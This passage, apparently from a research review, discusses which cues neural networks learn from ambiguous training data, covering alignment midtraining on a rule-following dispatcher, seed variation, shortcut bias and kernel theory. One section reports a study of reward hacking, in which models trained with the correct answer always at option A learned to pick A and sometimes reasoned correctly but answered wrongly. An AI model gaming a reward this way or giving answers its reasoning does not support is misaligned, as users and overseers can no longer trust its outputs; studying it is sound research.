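A causal test requires training networks differently at first and then on the same ambiguous data. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using language models of up to 110 billion parameters, about a thousand times the size of RoBERTa. *Midtraining* is training on documents after pretraining and before a model learns to follow instructions.

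In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One group of models was trained on documents about dispatchers that follow a Charter, a list of rules that covers factors such as a crew's skill and how many voyages it has had that year, but never mentions price. Another group was trained on documents about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit, and a control group was trained on unrelated text. All the models then received the same instruction training and 8,192 examples of assignments. The researchers set the prices so that the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew in every ambiguous example, which made the Charter and price equally and fully predictive in those examples.

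The table gives the conflict-test results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, after 190 million tokens of midtraining (a token is a word or part of one). Each cell shows how often the model chose the Charter's crew, followed by how often it chose the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the Charter |
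|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

The first column is the strongest evidence for the view. The models were fine-tuned on identical examples but came to follow opposite rules, depending on the text they had been trained on earlier. The amount of earlier text also mattered for a 12-billion-parameter model, which followed the Charter in 18% of conflicts after 1 million tokens and in 65% after 50 million. But a 4-billion-parameter model chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time, whatever its earlier training text.

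But 164 conflicting examples, or 2% of the fine-tuning data, were enough to overturn the Charter preference. The paper describes the effect as a reversal in both directions, but in its results the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the crew the Charter called for. After the reversal, the Charter-trained model could recite the Charter as well as before, and its answers in conversation still expressed a preference for following the rules.

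These experiments show that earlier training can cause a network to rely on one feature rather than another. Baines and colleagues did not measure whether the training made the rule easier to extract, so it is unclear whether that explains the effect. About half of the Charter documents contained worked examples of dispatchers applying the rules. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the Charter in 37% of conflicts instead of 65%, compared with 22% for the control. Much of the effect therefore came from documents that showed the decision being made, and training on those is closer to training on the task than to making a cue easier to detect.

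Most results also come from a single training run. The control version of a 27-billion-parameter model followed the Charter between 26% and 43% of the time, depending on how much unrelated text it was trained on. That variation is too small to explain the gap between 90% and 5%, but it makes smaller differences hard to interpret.

### Questions whose correct answer is always A

A pretrained model may already be able to solve a task when it is trained on data that contain a shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at option A in all 1,266 training questions. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning, rewarding the correct option and the required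 answer format. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

After the biased training, many of the smaller models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it on 99% of test questions, and its accuracy was 26%, about what guessing would give. After training on shuffled options, it chose A 33% of the time and its accuracy was 67%. Llama 3.1-8B chose A on 94% of questions after the biased training, while the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than several models that were less affected.

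Both cues were perfect in the data, but choosing A always earned the full reward for correctness, while solving the problem earned it only when the model got the mathematics right. A model that solves 67% of the problems can therefore earn about 50% more by always choosing A, so for such a model the experiment is not a pure test of preference. A model that already solves nearly every problem has much less to gain, which may be why the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut. Earlier training could decide the outcome in this way without affecting how easy the position is to detect.

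The training schedule probably also helped the models learn the shortcut. They answered with a single letter in the first stage, gave the answer before the reasoning in the second, and reasoned first only in the last. They could therefore learn the position rule before they were able to work through the problem ahead of answering. The study has no run that begins with reasoning, so how much this mattered cannot be determined from it.

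The models that followed position could sometimes still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways. An automatic check identified responses where the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution.

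| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always A | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two methods give very different figures for Qwen2.5-3B. A model that always chose A would be wrong on roughly 75% of the questions, so the judge's figure would mean it solved most of the problems it then answered wrongly. The number check supports a much weaker claim. Both methods show that mismatches between reasoning and answer were far more common after the biased training.

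### When earlier training favours the unwanted cue

On this view, pretraining can favour a cue that the designers do not want. Warstadt and colleagues found that their networks strongly tended to classify sentences by whether they were in title case, with most words capitalised, rather than by any of the grammatical cues. The networks showed little tendency to use sentence length, another surface cue. Title case marks headings and names in ordinary text, so it may have been useful to represent during pretraining, though the study did not test this.

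Similarly, in the dispatcher experiments, most models without documents about either rule chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's. Baines and colleagues had expected pretraining to produce some preference for profit, even though they set the task in an invented world. Adding up prices may also be easier than working through an ordered list of rules, and the control group cannot separate the two explanations.

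A shortcut learned in one stage of fine-tuning can persist through the next. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for another 200 steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and logic. The question set is small, but the preference had carried over to subjects that neither stage of training covered.

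Unwanted cues can also be much less visible than a letter or a capital. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers fine-tuning data selected in a way that introduces a second feature, such as a political leaning, which the model cannot distinguish from the task. It treats a language model's responses as a mixture of personas and fine-tuning as a change in how much each persona contributes. On this account, training on a narrow task can strengthen a persona that brings the unwanted feature into unrelated answers.

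Designers would therefore want to know before fine-tuning which cue is easier for a particular network. They can use Lovering and colleagues' measure to find out only if they can label each cue separately, which requires examples that have one cue without the other. They could also add such examples to the training data, and in the experiments on grammar and on dispatchers, a small number often changed the outcome. Without such examples, designers can't use the measure or resolve the ambiguity in the data.

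## The view that the choice is partly chance

Chance may sometimes determine which cue a network relies on, in which case none of the preceding views could predict it. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, which a computer generates from a number called the *random seed*. If nothing else favors one cue over another, the seed can determine which one the network relies on, so two runs of the same procedure with different seeds may produce networks that rely on different cues.

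On this view, a theory should predict the share of training runs that follow each cue. The other views, taken strictly, imply a share close to 0% or 100%. Measuring the share takes many runs, and an average over them can mislead. If networks follow colour on average in half of the images where the cues conflict, each network may follow colour about half the time, or half of the networks may always follow it and the rest never.

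### A thousand agents in a small maze

The most thorough test of this view in reinforcement learning is *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained just over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of a maze by Langosco and colleagues. In the original maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line, so they seemed to follow colour rather than shape.

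Shrinking each picture of the original maze from 512 to 64 pixels a side, as the agent's input required, made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore used small mazes of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours. A training run then took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents per condition with different seeds. The seed determined the initial weights and the training mazes, so the agents also differed slightly in their data.

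They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching the same object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. They also recorded the number of steps to distinguish an agent with an unexpected preference from one that could no longer navigate. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one took about 96.

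The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original maze. When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate. Changing the line's colour apparently made many agents follow shape instead of colour.

### How a colour channel can look like a preference for shape

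Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives a picture. It receives three grids of numbers, one each for the brightness of red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background by looking at either the red or the green grid.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
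| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour. If the line is green instead, the agent sees exactly what it saw in training, so it goes to the line and seems to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red grid should do the reverse in both tests.

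To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. In a linear regression, an agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

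That is substantial support, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. Both tests also include the red line, so anything that made an agent ignore red lines would produce the correlation. The colour grid cannot fully explain the agents' preferences, because the gem is as bright as the green line in the green grid. An agent that uses this grid and still does not choose the gem must also be responding to shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned both shape and colour.

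The backgrounds probably explain why a red line and a green line gave such different results at first. The textures contain more of some colours than others, which can make an object stand out more in one grid than in another. The results were much more alike with black backgrounds. The difference disappeared with grey backgrounds, although more agents lost their ability to navigate.

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red grid, so the agents had no choice of grid, and they were expected not to misgeneralise. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly, which the researchers could not explain. This result is evidence against the colour grid as a complete explanation, but it supports a role for chance, because the agents differed only in their seed.

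*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that shape tended to influence its agents' choices more than colour did, so colour does not generally beat shape in mazes. It trained only one agent for each of its 108 training sequences without distracting objects, so those agents cannot be used to measure how much the seed alone would have changed the results.

### Outliers among 512 agents

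Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three grids, so agents can solve the task in more ways. They gave every agent 11 tests with different pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Two others had no preference for a white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, though it strongly favoured purple lines.

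A search through so many results will turn up some oddities by luck, and the researchers think one of their own findings, a slightly circular set of preferences, is probably a statistical artefact. But each test used 1,000 mazes, so the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the strong preferences are real properties of those agents. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a study with ten seeds has only a 2% chance of including one.

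### Variation between runs in supervised learning

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in networks trained on labelled data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies therefore differed in ways the ordinary test did not measure, but this does not show that they relied on different cues.

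Their work on the language network BERT is closer to the question of which features a network relies on. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then tested whether the networks rated sentences about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to sentences about a man or a woman. The 100 networks were about equally good at the task but relied on gender to very different degrees. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

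In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. A network can often get this right by checking whether all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but that rule fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

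All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On pairs with subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Most copies therefore relied heavily on word overlap, and the seed affected how heavily. Accuracy varied much less on some other constructions. On passive sentences such as "the senators were helped by the managers", every copy scored between 0% and 4% when the second sentence reversed the roles.

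McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract training equally, so the choice among them is arbitrary. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that copies of the model that used syntax and those that used word overlap lay in separate basins of the loss.

McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2018, that used a fully ambiguous training set, unlike the BERT and ImageNet experiments. Researchers trained 100 networks of each of six types on artificial data that fit both of two rules. Networks of some types followed the same rule in every run, while in other types some networks strongly favored one rule and some the other.

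### A recent test with brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) confirm in a similar experiment, reported in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, that the seed can change which rule a network learns. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, every string labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, all properly nested, and every string labelled false had unequal numbers. Counting and nesting were therefore both fully predictive. The conflict test used strings with equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, such as "))((".

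The 270 networks covered 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay, each with five sets of initial weights and three orderings of the data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the conflict test, changing either the initial weights or the data order could shift the share of answers that fit the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

The seed's effect depended on the network. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed the counting rule. Of the 30 trained without it, 12 followed that rule and the other 18 answered according to the first bracket alone. The first bracket gives the wrong label for half of the false training strings, so these 18 must have used another rule on strings like those in training. Two-layer networks tended to give the nesting answer. Three-layer networks varied most, with 20 of 90 following the counting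 rule almost completely and 13 giving the nesting answer at least 90% of the time, though they differed in width and weight decay as well as seed.

A network's choice may also depend on when training stops. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language networks trained from some random seeds settled on one grammatical rule, while others kept switching between rules. Their training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were stable throughout, so neither measure would have revealed the switching.

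### When the seed should matter

Scimeca and colleagues, by contrast, found almost the same ranking of cues in all ten runs of each architecture. The findings could both hold if chance matters most when cues are about equally easy to extract, and little when one is much easier than the others. The red and green grids of a yellow line are nearly interchangeable, whereas colour is much easier to extract than orientation.

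The two-layer calculation from the section on ease of extraction can show how sharp this effect might be. The following variant is again an illustration, not a published result. Let the larger cue have size $r$ and the smaller one size 1. Instead of starting both weights at 0.01, let the seed draw the starting weights $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.02. The shares of the output that come from the two cues then grow as

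$$s_1=r\,\varepsilon_1e^{2rG},\qquad s_2=\varepsilon_2e^{2G}$$

where $G$ is the accumulated push from the loss. The smaller cue's share reaches 1 when $e^{2G}=1/\varepsilon_2$. At that point, the larger cue's share is $r\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^{\,r}$, so the smaller cue is ahead only if $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2^{\,r}/r$. Averaging over the random draws gives

$$\Pr(\text{smaller cue wins})=\frac{0.02^{\,r-1}}{r(r+1)}$$

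| Size of the larger cue relative to the smaller | Runs in which the smaller cue wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0.3% |

In this model, a 10% advantage still leaves much to the seed, but a twofold advantage leaves almost nothing.

The best evidence for the reconciliation comes from the slab experiments of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues. Networks with different random starts came to rely on different cues when all the cues were equally simple, but not when one was simpler. The maze results fit too, since changing the backgrounds changed how the agents split between colours. But nobody measured how easily an agent could extract each colour from each background.

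The card-sorting results also fit, but ten runs are a small sample. Even if all ten agree, as many as 26% of runs could differ, at 95% confidence. A share that large is less likely because three architectures agreed. On the face photographs, where no cue dominated, the fully connected network varied slightly more between runs, but its ranking of the cues stayed the same.

The bracket experiment is harder to explain by ease and chance. Networks generally took longer to settle on nesting than on counting, which suggests nesting is the harder rule. Yet two-layer networks leaned towards nesting, and only 2% leaned clearly towards counting. Either time to learn is a poor measure of ease here, or something else affected the choice.

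The reconciliation would also be circular if the only evidence that two cues are equally easy were that runs split between them. A proper test would measure ease beforehand, change it in small steps, and train many seeds at each step. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, but they varied the amount of relevant data rather than the ease of a cue. They replaced parts of a small pretrained language model with random weights and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most runs failed to learn the answer format. With 10%, the runs split into those that learned it and those that did not, and with more than 20%, all of them learned it. Similarly, *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found that runs differed mainly near the limit of what its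 networks could learn, though it had only three runs per setting. In both studies, the seed mattered most in a narrow range of conditions, but they tested whether a network learns a skill at all, not which of two sufficient cues it uses.

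## How far ease of extraction outweighs predictiveness

When two cues are both perfectly predictive, even a slight difference in how easy they are to extract can decide which one a network uses. Experiments in which the easier cue is sometimes wrong show how strong this preference is. If ease mattered only between equally predictive cues, a few errors in the easier cue should be enough to turn the network towards the better one, so a network that keeps relying on the easier cue is evidence that ease can outweigh predictiveness.

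Testing how far ease of extraction outweighs predictiveness requires varying the two separately. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the feature strengths in the theory of gradient starvation mix the two, so they built data in which each can be set independently.

### Two cues with adjustable ease

Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers. The first, $z_s$, is the *shortcut cue*, which is easier to extract. The second, $z_c$, is the *core cue*, which is at least as predictive. Given the label, the two numbers follow a normal distribution:

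$$\begin{pmatrix}z_s\\z_c\end{pmatrix}\Big|\,y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}y\mu_s\\y\mu_c\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\\sigma_{sc}&1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

The best guess of the label from one cue alone is that cue's sign, and the mean $\mu_i$ determines how often that guess is right. In the main experiments, the core cue was right 90% of the time ($\mu_c\approx1.28$), the shortcut cue was right at most 90% of the time, and $\sigma_{sc}$ was 0.6. Neither cue was perfect, so these data are not an ambiguous training set in the strict sense. Even the best combination of two 90% cues is wrong on about 8% of examples.

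The network receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ only through 100 numbers that mix them. Hermann and colleagues control the availability of each cue in two ways.

*Amplification* is the size of a cue in the input. Each cue has its own random direction $w_i$ of length 1, and the input is

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

A larger $\alpha_s$ represents a shortcut cue that has a wider range of values or appears many times in the input. *Nesting* is the amount of computation needed to recover a cue. Before adding a cue to the input, the researchers can pass its 100 numbers through $\eta_i$ layers of a random network. The network being trained then has to undo those layers.

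### Measuring excess reliance

Since some reliance on an imperfect cue is justified, Hermann and colleagues compare each trained network with an optimal linear classifier. They present both with 900 probe inputs that cover all combinations of the two cues evenly, and calculate

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

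$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{network}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the decision on probe $i$, which must be coded as 0 or 1 for reliance to have the range the paper states, $-1$ to $+1$. A network scores $+1$ if it uses only the shortcut cue, $-1$ if it uses only the core cue, and 0 if it uses both equally.

A network can have a positive shortcut bias and still rely more on the core cue. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier under the settings above gives the core cue about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and its reliance is about $-0.67$. A network with a bias of 0.5 would have a reliance of $-0.17$, so it would still follow the core cue more than the shortcut. The bias would have to exceed 0.67 to show that ease of extraction had made the network rely more on the shortcut.

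### What increased the bias

Hermann and colleagues' standard network had a depth of 8, a width of 128 and ReLU units. They trained it on 3,200 examples for 100 epochs with SGD and squared error, and averaged the results over ten runs. When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With strong enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core cue. The pattern did not depend on the correlation between the cues, since it also appeared with $\sigma_{sc}$ at 0.4 and 0.8.

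The researchers then varied one property at a time.

| Property varied | Setting | Effect on shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | shortcut 85% predictive, amplified 64 times as much as the core cue | deeper networks had more bias |
| Type of hidden unit | both cues 90% predictive, shortcut amplified 32 times as much, depth 2, width 128 | ReLU and tanh units gave more bias than linear ones |
| Nesting of the core cue | equal amplification, shortcut not nested | networks preferred the less nested cue |
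| Area of a shape in an image | both cues 90% predictive, shortcut shape up to five times as large | a larger shape gave more bias |

A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear networks had relatively little.

Amplification ratios of 32 and 64 are too large for these two comparisons to show much about how a network would treat cues of more similar size. The image experiment is more informative. Each image showed a circle and a square at random positions, and each shape's colour was set by the value of one cue. The smaller shape covered 400 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, under 1% of its area. With a circle four times the area of the square, a ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle's colour even when that colour was the less predictive cue. Objects and backgrounds in photographs often differ in area by a factor of four.

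Hermann and colleagues also used photographs in which the kind of bird was 99% predictive and the background less so. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. They found a similar gap between network and optimal classifier on photographs of faces, where the label was whether a person was rated attractive and the other cue was whether the person was smiling. Enlarging the birds or removing patches, colour or fine detail from the backgrounds made networks rely more on the birds. These changes also affected a new output layer on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

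The comparison with an optimal classifier may overstate the bias on photographs. The training sets contained at most about 1,200 images, which is probably too few for a network trained from scratch to learn to identify birds reliably. If a network could tell a water bird from a land bird in 80% of new photographs, its classification of the bird would match the label about 79% of the time, and a background that matches the label 90% of the time would be the better guide. Some of the apparent preference for ease would then be a sensible response to limited data. The changes to the backgrounds are stronger evidence that availability matters, because the networks' reliance on the background changed while its predictiveness stayed the same.

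### An easy cue against a more predictive one

Two experiments from 2020 had already tested an easy cue against a more predictive one. Hermann and Lampinen used examples made of 32 bits. A linear classifier could read the easy cue from the first 16. The hard cue, which matched the label 90% of the time, was an XOR of bits in the second half. An XOR depends on whether bits differ, so no single bit correlates with it. The researchers trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then made one cue uninformative at a time to measure reliance on the other.

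The network was able to learn the XOR cue, since it relied on that cue when the easy one was barely predictive. But when the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the XOR cue. Ease thus outweighed a ten-point difference in predictiveness, although the network had few examples from which to learn the harder rule.

Shah and colleagues gave the harder cues a bigger advantage in one experiment. The data contained many 5-slab cues that predicted the label perfectly and a linear cue that was right 95% of the time, and the networks relied only on the linear cue. The linear cue separated the classes on 90% of examples. On the other 10%, its value fell at random in the gap between the two classes, from $-0.1$ to 0.1, and carried no information about the label.

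This result is the strongest evidence that ease can outweigh predictiveness. The examples on which the linear cue was unreliable were also easy to recognise, because the cue was close to zero on all of them and on no others. A network could have kept using the linear cue for the other 90% of examples and learned one slab cue for these, but unreliability on 10% of examples was not enough to make the networks do so.

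### Why linear networks show so little bias

Linear networks showed low bias in the 2023 experiments, but in the two-cue calculation in the section on ease of extraction, a linear model relied four times as much on a cue twice the size. The results differ because only the calculation used perfectly predictive cues.

Let $v_s$ and $v_c$ be the weights that a linear model puts on $z_s$ and $z_c$, after accounting for amplification. When the cues are noisy, a single pair of values gives the lowest squared error, because each cue offsets some of the other's errors. Amplifying the shortcut changes how quickly gradient descent approaches that pair but not the pair itself. A linear network that trains for long enough therefore gets close to the optimal reliance, however much the shortcut is amplified.

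In the two-cue calculation, both cues always have the same sign as the label and a fixed size, so every pair of weights with $v_1+v_2=1$ gives zero squared error, including 0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent from zero stops at 0.8 and 0.2, and further training does not correct the imbalance because the error is already zero.

The same reasoning may also explain why nonlinear networks are biased even when the cues are noisy. A linear function of these inputs has only two weights, one for each cue. The standard network had over 100,000 weights and only 3,200 training examples, so it could probably fit many of the exceptions to the shortcut individually instead of relying more on the core cue. Hermann and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the bias should shrink as the number of examples grows.

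### The neural tangent kernel

Researchers have tried to derive the preference for easy cues from the *neural tangent kernel*, a function $k(x,x')$ that describes how much a small gradient step on example $x'$ changes a network's output for $x$. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training. The network's outputs on the training set can then be split into separate patterns, called eigenvectors, that training fits independently. With squared error, the part of the error that lies along pattern $i$ shrinks in proportion to

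$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $t$ is training time and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's *eigenvalue*. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the smaller one's pattern still has 63% of its error when the larger one's has only 1%. A cue that corresponds to a large eigenvalue is therefore easy to learn in a precise sense.

Hermann and colleagues used this theory to compare linear networks with ReLU networks that have one hidden layer. They measured how strongly the predictor responds to a change in the scale of each cue, and call this the sensitivity $\zeta_i$. In linear networks, the sensitivities are always equal. In ReLU networks, using an approximation to the kernel, they first differ in the ninth derivative:

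$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=\frac{5670}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the amplification of cue $i$, $\mu_i$ is its mean, and $A\mu$ is the vector with entries $a_1\mu_1$ and $a_2\mu_2$. Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. Hermann and colleagues interpret this as giving the exact amount of extra availability that makes up for lower predictiveness. On that reading, an 85% cue would match a 90% cue if it were amplified about 1.24 times as much as the 90% cue, and a 60% cue would match it if amplified about five times as much.

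The proof gives little support for these exchange rates. It assumes that variation within each class is close to zero while the means stay fixed. In that limit both cues predict the label perfectly, and $\mu_i$ only affects how large a cue is. The paper's numerical check used a standard deviation of 0.01 and means of at least 0.1, so both cues were effectively perfect there too. The theorem therefore applies more to ambiguous training sets than to the 90% cues in the experiments. For perfect cues, the theorem and the two-cue calculation both imply that the larger cue has more influence.

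The result for linear networks also needs care. According to the same theory, the linear predictor is proportional to

$$a_1^2\mu_1z_1+a_2^2\mu_2z_2$$

With equal means and amplifications of 2 and 1, the first cue gets four times the weight of the second. The sensitivities are equal only because the linear kernel has a single pattern available, so slightly rescaling a cue cannot change the predictor's direction. A linear network can therefore be "unbiased" by this definition and still rely mostly on one of two perfectly predictive cues.

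Lim and colleagues argue that assuming little variation within groups is risky, because real examples are widely scattered. Their 2026 analysis covers linear networks on data where most examples follow a shortcut and a minority do not. If the groups of examples have means $m_k$ at right angles to each other, the size of the trained network's weight on group $k$'s direction is

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|m_k\|}{V+\pi_k\|m_k\|^2}$$

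where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the examples and $V$ is the average variance within groups. Take two groups with means of length 1 that contain 95% and 5% of the examples. When $V$ is 1, the weights are about 0.49 and 0.05, a ratio of ten to one. When $V$ is 0.001, they are nearly equal. The larger group corresponds to a larger eigenvalue in both cases, so the network learns it sooner, but the imbalance lasts only if the examples are scattered.

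This imbalance does not conflict with the small bias that Hermann and colleagues found in linear networks. The formula gives the best possible linear predictor for the data, and they subtract that predictor's reliance when they calculate bias. The formula therefore shows why a network can fail on exceptions to a shortcut without any excess preference for easily extracted features. Lim and colleagues also report that in natural image sets, labels based on the shortcut were less predictive than the true labels but lined up better with the kernel's top patterns. This supports the 2023 finding that networks can rely on a more available cue at the expense of a more predictive one.

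### The case that more data corrects the choice

The experiments in which ease won used training sets of a fixed size. Marty and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on that size. In their account, a network minimises the length of a *two-part code*, which consists of a rule and the labels given that rule. The expected length, apart from a constant that is the same for every rule, is

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

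where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe rule $p$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. The rule is a fixed cost and the errors are a cost per example, so errors matter more as the data grow. A complex rule $c$ overtakes a simple rule $s$ at

$$N^*=\frac{L(c)-L(s)}{D(s)-D(c)}$$

Suppose the complex rule makes no errors and takes 2,000 more bits to describe, a figure invented for this example. The following table shows when the complex rule should take over. The number of bits per label is the entropy of a cue that is right with the given probability.

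| How often the simple cue is right | Bits per label | Examples needed to switch | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | about 2,500 | about 620 |
| 95% | 0.286 | about 7,000 | about 350 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 25,000 | about 250 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 175,000 | about 175 |
| 100% | 0 | never | none exist |

As the simple cue becomes more accurate, the total number of examples needed for the network to choose the more predictive feature rises steeply. The number of exceptions needed falls slowly, because each exception takes more bits to encode when exceptions are less expected. On this account, a few hundred exceptions in the training set can be enough to correct the network's choice, even if they are a tiny share of the data.

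Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In one setup, the digit always predicted the correct group and its colour did so 75% of the time. Small networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on the digit when they had many.

In another arrangement, the digit was the simple cue and predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. A pattern of 32 pixels at the edge of the image showed which of two environments the picture came from. Red meant 5 to 9 in one environment and 0 to 4 in the other, so colour alone carried no information about the label, but colour and pattern together predicted it perfectly. To use them, a network had to learn which environment each of 100 arbitrary patterns belonged to. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and shifted with more data to colour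 and pattern, the more predictive cue but not the one the designers would want.

The researchers varied how noisy the cues were and how many patterns a network had to memorise. The amount of data at which networks switched from one cue to the other correlated at 0.976 with the amount the theory predicted. The networks switched gradually, using both cues for a while, whereas the theory considers only rules that use one cue or the other. All the results come from small fully connected networks and simple images, because estimating the length of a rule requires training a network many times.

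That estimate also means the account conflicts less with ease of extraction than it first appears to. Like Lovering and colleagues, Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule by how many examples the network needs to learn that cue alone. If bits measured only the length of a program, amplifying a cue would hardly matter, because a faint cue and a strong one need almost the same rule. But a faint cue can take more examples to learn, and therefore more bits, so the account can be compatible with the preference that Hermann and colleagues found. The remaining disagreement is over whether enough data overcomes that preference.

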